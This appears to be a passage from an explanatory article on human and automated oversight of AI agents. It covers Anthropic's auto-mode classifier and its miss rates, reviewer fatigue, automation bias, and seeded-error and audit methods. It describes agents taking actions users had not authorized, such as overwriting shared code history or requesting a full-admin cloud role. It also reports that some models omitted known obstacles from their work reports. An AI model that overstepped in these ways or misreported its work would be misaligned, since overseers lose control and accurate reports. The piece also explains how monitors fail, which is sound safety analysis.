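The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's attempted actions, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic removed the explanations so that they could not persuade the classifier to approve an action. The classifier checks whether the user authorized the action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help. If a user asks the agent to "cancel my job" and the agent picks the job with the most similar name, the classifier should block the cancellation,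 because the job might belong to someone else.

The agent receives the reason for a blocked action and looks for a safer way to continue. Claude Code brings in the user only after three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session. A false alarm therefore usually leads the agent to try again without interrupting anyone, whereas in a hospital it takes up a nurse's time.

### What the second stage gains and costs

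Anthropic reports that the first stage alone flags 8.5% of harmless actions and misses 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the classifier flags only 0.4% of harmless actions but misses 17% of dangerous ones. To see what this means in practice, assume that 10 of every 10,000 actions are dangerous:

| Expected result per 10,000 actions | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions flagged | 849 | 40 |
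| Dangerous actions flagged | 9.3 | 8.3 |
| All actions flagged | 858 | 48 |
| Share of flagged actions that are dangerous (PPV) | 1% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |

The second stage removes about 810 flags and adds one miss. This would probably be worthwhile if a person had to review every flag, because someone who reads 858 requests to find nine dangerous ones could easily overlook more than one through fatigue. But if the flags only make the agent try again, nobody gets tired, and the extra false alarms mainly slow the work. A team whose agents can do serious damage might then accept more false alarms.

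The example combines rates from different datasets. The false-alarm rate comes from 10,000 real actions in sessions run by Anthropic's employees, whose work may not resemble other people's. The miss rate comes from only 52 dangerous actions. If the classifier missed nine of them (17%), the 95% confidence interval for the miss rate is about 9% to 30%. Anthropic found those 52 actions because an employee had refused each one or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the test excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and the classifier may do worse on those.

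In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorized by the user. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent might overwrite the code's shared history. The request is related to that action but doesn't authorize it. Hospital watchers have a similar difficulty when they know an alarm is true but don't know enough about the patient to tell whether it matters.

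Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backward for someone who carefully reviews every action, and it still advises users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. It ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers to see how many users review prompts that carefully.

### Harm in real sessions

To find out whether auto mode leads to less harm overall, which error rates don't show, Anthropic looked at Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded each session on how severe any harm was, from 0 to 10, and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A score of 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a company's live database. Harm that scored 7 or higher and that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto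 mode.

This is the most direct evidence that filtering can be safer than asking users to approve each action, because it concerns real work and damage. But the percentages cover only flagged sessions. If the safety systems flagged more harmless sessions in one mode than in the other, the percentages would differ even if both modes were equally safe. To rule this out, Anthropic would need to report harm as a share of all sessions in each mode.

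Users also chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model assigned the grades, and Anthropic both makes the product and published the comparison. The gap held at every level of severity tested, but a systematic difference in users or flagging could affect every level.

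### How many actions people should review

When a filter sends actions to a person, someone must decide how many to send. Sending more seems safer, but each one uses some of the reviewer's attention. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this trade-off with 125 possible actions by a coding agent. A guard, meaning a program that scores each action for risk, escalated those above a threshold to a human reviewer and allowed the rest. The chance that the reviewer correctly judged an action after *n* earlier reviews was

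*r*(*n*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *n* − *C*))

where *C* is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer makes no mistakes at first, then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further review, and reaches a floor of 20% after 65. A dangerous action gets through if the guard allows it or the reviewer wrongly approves it. Turan varied the threshold and found the safest rate of escalation for three capacities:

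| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share of actions to escalate | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if all are escalated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In every case, escalating everything was less safe than escalating about two thirds. The low-risk actions tired the reviewer, who then approved dangerous ones.

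As Turan states, this result follows from the assumed fatigue curve, which is not based on data from people. In the model, reviewers never recover, so breaks and rotation cannot help, and fresh reviewers make no mistakes, unlike real ones. Turan chose hard cases and labeled them himself, so two thirds of the 125 actions counted as dangerous. The percentages therefore don't apply to ordinary work, in which nearly all actions are harmless. The simulation is more useful for framing the decision. A team would need to measure how quickly its own reviewers' accuracy falls before setting a limit.

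Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, makes a similar argument without a model. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing*, he says that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions do a good job at first but soon do a poor one, and he compares them to nurses who have heard weeks of false alarms. He proposes "accountability end to end" instead, which means that the person who deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does. Each agent has its own identity, and activity logs record on whose behalf it acted. Amazon also limits each agent's permissions.

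Accountability gives people a reason to deploy agents carefully, but it doesn't stop a harmful action already under way. According to Amazon Web Services' *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a person should make the final decision when an agent wants to change valuable live data, start a financial transaction or send sensitive information outside the organization. Routine, low-risk actions should not need approval, because asking too often makes approval reflexive and puts the blame on reviewers who were bound to fail.

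AI developers, government institutes and academics convened by Singapore in May 2026 reached much the same position. They agreed that people cannot approve every step once agents carry out long chains of actions. They recommend that people make decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is, with monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted checks for the rest. Like AWS, they say an agent should earn more autonomy by proving reliable.

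AWS proposes judging an agent's reliability by recording what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened next. If the agent and the person agree for long enough on one type of operation, the organization can move from approving those actions beforehand to reviewing them afterwards, and eventually to letting the agent act alone. It can require approval again if problems appear. But a reviewer who approves everything by habit will agree with the agent almost perfectly, so agreement is evidence of reliability only if the organization has separately checked that its reviewers would have caught a bad recommendation.

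## When a wrong AI output looks right

Even the best filter leaves some decisions to a person, who has to recognize the bad ones. To measure how often people do, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it. Testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behavior.

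They blocked 143 of the commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that 800 commands were blocked by the classifier alone and six by the tester alone, from which the other figures follow:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

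Blocking every command that either the testers or the classifier caught would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than the classifier alone. If their mistakes had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands the classifier allowed. They caught six, so the commands that got past the classifier were probably harder for people to catch too.

Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one such command, so this compares different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been quicker and less careful from the start. But even if fatigue explained the whole drop, cutting the number of prompts would still leave testers approving about 83% of dangerous commands.

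These rates may be lower than they would be in ordinary work, because the testers were not working on their own projects. A developer whose own database was at risk would presumably check more carefully. But the commands were clearly dangerous, and subtler ones would be easier to miss. Anthropic makes auto mode and published the result in the article announcing it as the default, so an independent repeat with developers working on their own code would be valuable.

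### Accepting what is usually right

Automation bias means accepting an automated system's outputs or actions without enough checking. It is close to the reverse of the "crying wolf" effect, in which nurses discount alarms because most need no response. Reviewers accept an AI output because most outputs are fine. A more accurate AI system therefore gives them a reason to stop checking, whereas nurses have a reason to respond when alarms become more accurate.

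The problem is older than language models. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox*, professional pilots in flight simulators made errors about 55% of the time when the automation was wrong, even though the information they needed to catch the mistake was in front of them.

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 physicians in Pakistan who had taken 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output. Each diagnosed six written cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. One group's recommendations were all correct, and the researchers inserted errors into three of the other group's six. The first group scored 84.9% on average and the second 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the errors affected scores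 only on the three cases that contained them, the gap on those cases was about twice as large.

No group worked without AI, so the experiment can't show whether the flawed advice made physicians perform worse than they would have alone. Some of the gap may be the lost benefit of good advice. The result is still discouraging for someone designing a review process, because these physicians had recent training in spotting such errors and let many through.

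Experienced radiologists are also misled by wrong AI suggestions, though less than inexperienced ones. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was right, very experienced radiologists classified about 82% of the images correctly, and inexperienced ones about 80%. When it was wrong, those figures fell to 46% and 20%.

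Reviewers may also lose the experience that protects them. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that people who hand work to AI agents get less practice at the skills they need to supervise them. Much of the evidence in this position paper comes from other kinds of automation, so it is still unclear how fast people supervising agents lose these skills. The World Economic Forum article recommends regular practice without the system, just as pilots must practice flying without autopilot.

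### What the reviewer has to go on

A nurse who doubts an alarm can look at the patient, but someone who doubts an AI output may have to redo the work. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude tried to use a cloud role that grants full administrative control. A classifier caught the mismatch. A person reading the request would have needed to know, or look up, what that role allows. Checking a legal argument or a market forecast can take far longer.

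People save time by relying on signs that an output is good. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies in which users took fluent writing or citations as evidence of accuracy. Experienced developers assumed that an agent would do what its plan described, and that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts often work, but a language model can produce fluent prose and plausible citations even when the content is false.

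This also makes it hard to set a threshold. Hospitals can argue about whether an oxygen alarm should sound at 85% or 90%, because lower saturation generally means greater danger. Plausibility is not a scale of that kind. Suppose a filter scores outputs by how plausible they look, and wrong outputs score just as well as right ones. Any threshold then flags the same share of both, so *s* = *f*, and the formula for positive predictive value reduces to

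PPV = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*s*) = *p*

The flagged outputs are no more likely to be wrong than the rest. Reid and colleagues note that language models frequently misstate their confidence, so a model's stated confidence may not help much. It is easier to rank actions by their consequences. A team can decide that deleting data needs more scrutiny than reading it, even if the team can't tell which deletions are mistakes.

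Omissions are even harder to catch, because the reviewer sees nothing to doubt. In OpenAI's evaluations, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol were more likely than the earlier GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of reports on their work, according to the safety summary that Mowshowitz (2026) discusses in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI gives the example of a missing file and says that added instructions in its coding agent, Codex, substantially reduce these omissions. A loose electrode sets off its own alarm, but an agent that couldn't open a file may still write a report that looks complete, which gives the reviewer no reason to ask about the file.

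### Filters that share the agent's errors

Smart alarms can check a heart trace against blood pressure because the two sensors fail for different reasons. Two language models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, in which case the second model will not catch the first one's error.

If an agent's errors go through two checks that each miss 20%, and the misses are unrelated, 4% get through both. If both checks miss the same errors, 20% get through and the second check adds nothing. Real systems will fall somewhere between these extremes, and a team can find out where only by testing the checks together.

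Some evidence suggests that AI judges favor AI work. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), the research group Epoch AI gave recent models tasks drawn from its own work and found that the models preferred their own output to better work by people. Judging such work is a different task from blocking dangerous commands, at which Anthropic's classifier did far better than the testers. But a team that uses one model to grade another's research or writing should compare the grades with those given by people who know the subject.

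### Rare errors are easier to miss

People also miss a larger share of what they are looking for when it seldom appears. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had volunteers look for tools in cluttered images:

| Share of images containing a target | Targets missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

Wolfe and colleagues repeated the effect with X-ray images of baggage in *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007). The searchers could still tell targets from clutter about as well as before, but they needed stronger evidence before they would report one. Haste may explain part of the effect. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff found that the effect largely disappeared when people could take back an answer. Later experiments, however, found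 that people still often missed some kinds of rare target. A short delay before an approved action runs, with a way to cancel it, would give reviewers the same chance to take back an answer.

The effect also occurs among experts doing their normal work. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's regular screening over nine months. Radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. When radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a single session, where half the cases showed cancer, they missed 12%.

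These percentages can't be transferred directly to AI review, which involves reading and reasoning more than scanning an image. If something similar happens there, reviewers would miss a larger share of a better AI system's errors, but that wouldn't necessarily make the system less safe, because it would make fewer errors to begin with. With the miss rates from the 2005 experiment, reviewers of 10,000 outputs would miss 160 errors if 10% of outputs were wrong and 30 if 1% were.

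This effect is another argument for filtering. When a filter removes harmless items, a larger share of the remaining items are wrong, so reviewers have more reason to expect an error in each one they open.

### Where the hospital comparison still holds

Nurses can look at the patient, but that does not make their job easy. Most of the intensive care alarms that Bonafide and colleagues filmed were accurate, so nurses had to decide whether each one mattered. A doctor who sees a drug alert has to make a similar judgment.

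Industrial operators can also face information that is wrong but looks right. To detect the false valve reading at the Milford Haven refinery, operators needed a second source, such as a comparison of the liquid flowing into and out of the vessel.

The two kinds of work therefore differ largely in how much effort checking takes. The more quickly a reviewer can check an AI output against the world, the more useful the hospital remedies are. A request to delete a named folder is fairly easy to check, because the reviewer can open the folder. Reid and colleagues place software at the easy end of the range, since programs can check its output and errors surface quickly. They place law and long-range planning at the hard end. Only a qualified practitioner can assess legal work, while a long-range plan has no correct answer to be compared with, and early mistakes in it compound.

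### Making outputs checkable

When output takes a lot of work to check, a team can ask the AI system for it in a form that a program can verify. The clearest example is in mathematics. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. The Xena Project's *...and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) reports that about 45% came with proof code in Lean, a programming language in which a small, trusted program verifies every step of a proof, however persuasive or confusing the accompanying prose is.

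A mathematician still has to confirm that the statement in the code is the one the manuscript claims to prove, but that usually takes much less time than checking the whole argument. The other 55%, or nearly 400 manuscripts, had no such code, so a person had to follow the reasoning. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts...* (2026), a sign error caused the withdrawals, and small errors of that kind are easy to miss.

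Few fields can have all their work checked this way. In most, a program or record can settle part of the question and leave a smaller part to the reviewer:

| AI output | What a check can settle | What a person still has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematical proof | Whether each step follows | Whether the formal statement matches the claim |
| Code change | Whether it passes tests that the agent did not write | Whether the tests cover what the user needs |
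| Deletion of data | Which records would go, and whether a backup exists | Whether the user asked for it |
| Legal memo | Whether the cited cases exist and contain the quoted words | Whether the argument holds, and whether a relevant case is missing |

The evidence for a check should come from somewhere other than the AI system's own account. If an agent can't open a file and doesn't report it, for example, the surrounding software can still log the failed attempt. A program could compare the log with the agent's report and flag any failed step that the report leaves out. Some omissions would then trigger ordinary alarms with a defined response. In this example, the reviewer would ask what the agent did without the file.

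Reviewers can also supply independent evidence if they decide before seeing the AI's output. Mitchell and colleagues point out that people are more likely to agree with an AI system when they see its decision before forming their own. Deciding every case unaided would defeat the purpose of using AI, but a team could require it for a small random sample and for decisions where an error would do the most damage.

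### Seeded errors and random audits

None of these measures shows how many errors a team's reviewers catch. The team can measure this with seeded errors, which are known, harmless test errors placed among real items. Airports do this with software called threat image projection, which adds pictures of weapons or explosives to X-ray images of real bags. If the screener doesn't respond, the software reveals the added picture and records a miss.

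A good score on such a test does not guarantee that the whole checkpoint works. ABC News reported in 2015 that undercover investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, although screeners had been working with projected images for years. The undercover tests also covered body scanners and hand searches, which projected images do not test. A team that seeds errors into its reviewers' queue should therefore also send some through the entire process, starting with the agent's request, to test the filter as well.

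Suppose a team seeds 40 errors over a month and its reviewers catch ten. The catch rate is 25%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 14% to 40%. The interval is wide, but even at its upper end, reviewers miss more than half of the errors. With 400 seeded errors and the same catch rate, the interval would narrow to about 21% to 29%.

The team can then estimate how many real errors got through. If reviewers caught five real errors in the same month, the best estimate of the total is 5 / 0.25 = 20, so 15 were missed. Replacing 0.25 with the ends of the interval gives between about 7 and 30 missed errors, and the true range is wider because the count of five is also subject to chance.

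This assumes that the seeded errors are as hard to spot as real ones. A test that used obviously destructive commands would show little about how reviewers handle requests like the billing one described earlier. Past mistakes that reviewers approved are better test cases, as long as the surrounding software blocks the test action whatever the reviewer decides. Anthropic's experiment used a simple version of this safeguard by changing only the text that testers saw.

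Filters need the same kind of test, with errors their developers have not seen. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions and shared some of the successful ones with Anthropic, which strengthened its classifier against them. Apollo then tested the classifier on attacks it had not shared. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Overall, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The attacks were deliberately malicious, so the figures don't apply to an agent's ordinary mistakes.

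How often a team should seed errors depends on its purpose. The mammogram study was right to spread its cases over nine months, because it was measuring normal performance and the cases would barely change how often radiologists saw cancer. To make reviewers more alert, a team would need to seed errors more often. Wolfe and colleagues found in a 2007 study that short bursts of practice with many targets and immediate feedback helped people keep finding rare targets afterwards. Reviewers who expect more errors will probably also refuse more good requests, so the team should count those refusals too.

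Seeded errors can test only for mistakes that someone thought to invent, but random audits can find others. A second reviewer thoroughly examines a random sample of approved outputs without seeing the first reviewer's reasons, redoing the work if necessary. The sample must include outputs that nobody flagged, because omissions and shared errors end up among them.

Auditors also miss some harmful actions, so they need a larger sample. If they recognize only half of them, ruling out a rate of one harmful action in 1,000 takes about 6,000 clean results instead of 3,000. Few teams can redo that much work by hand. Others can audit a larger share of the actions that would be hardest to undo and accept a less precise estimate for the rest.
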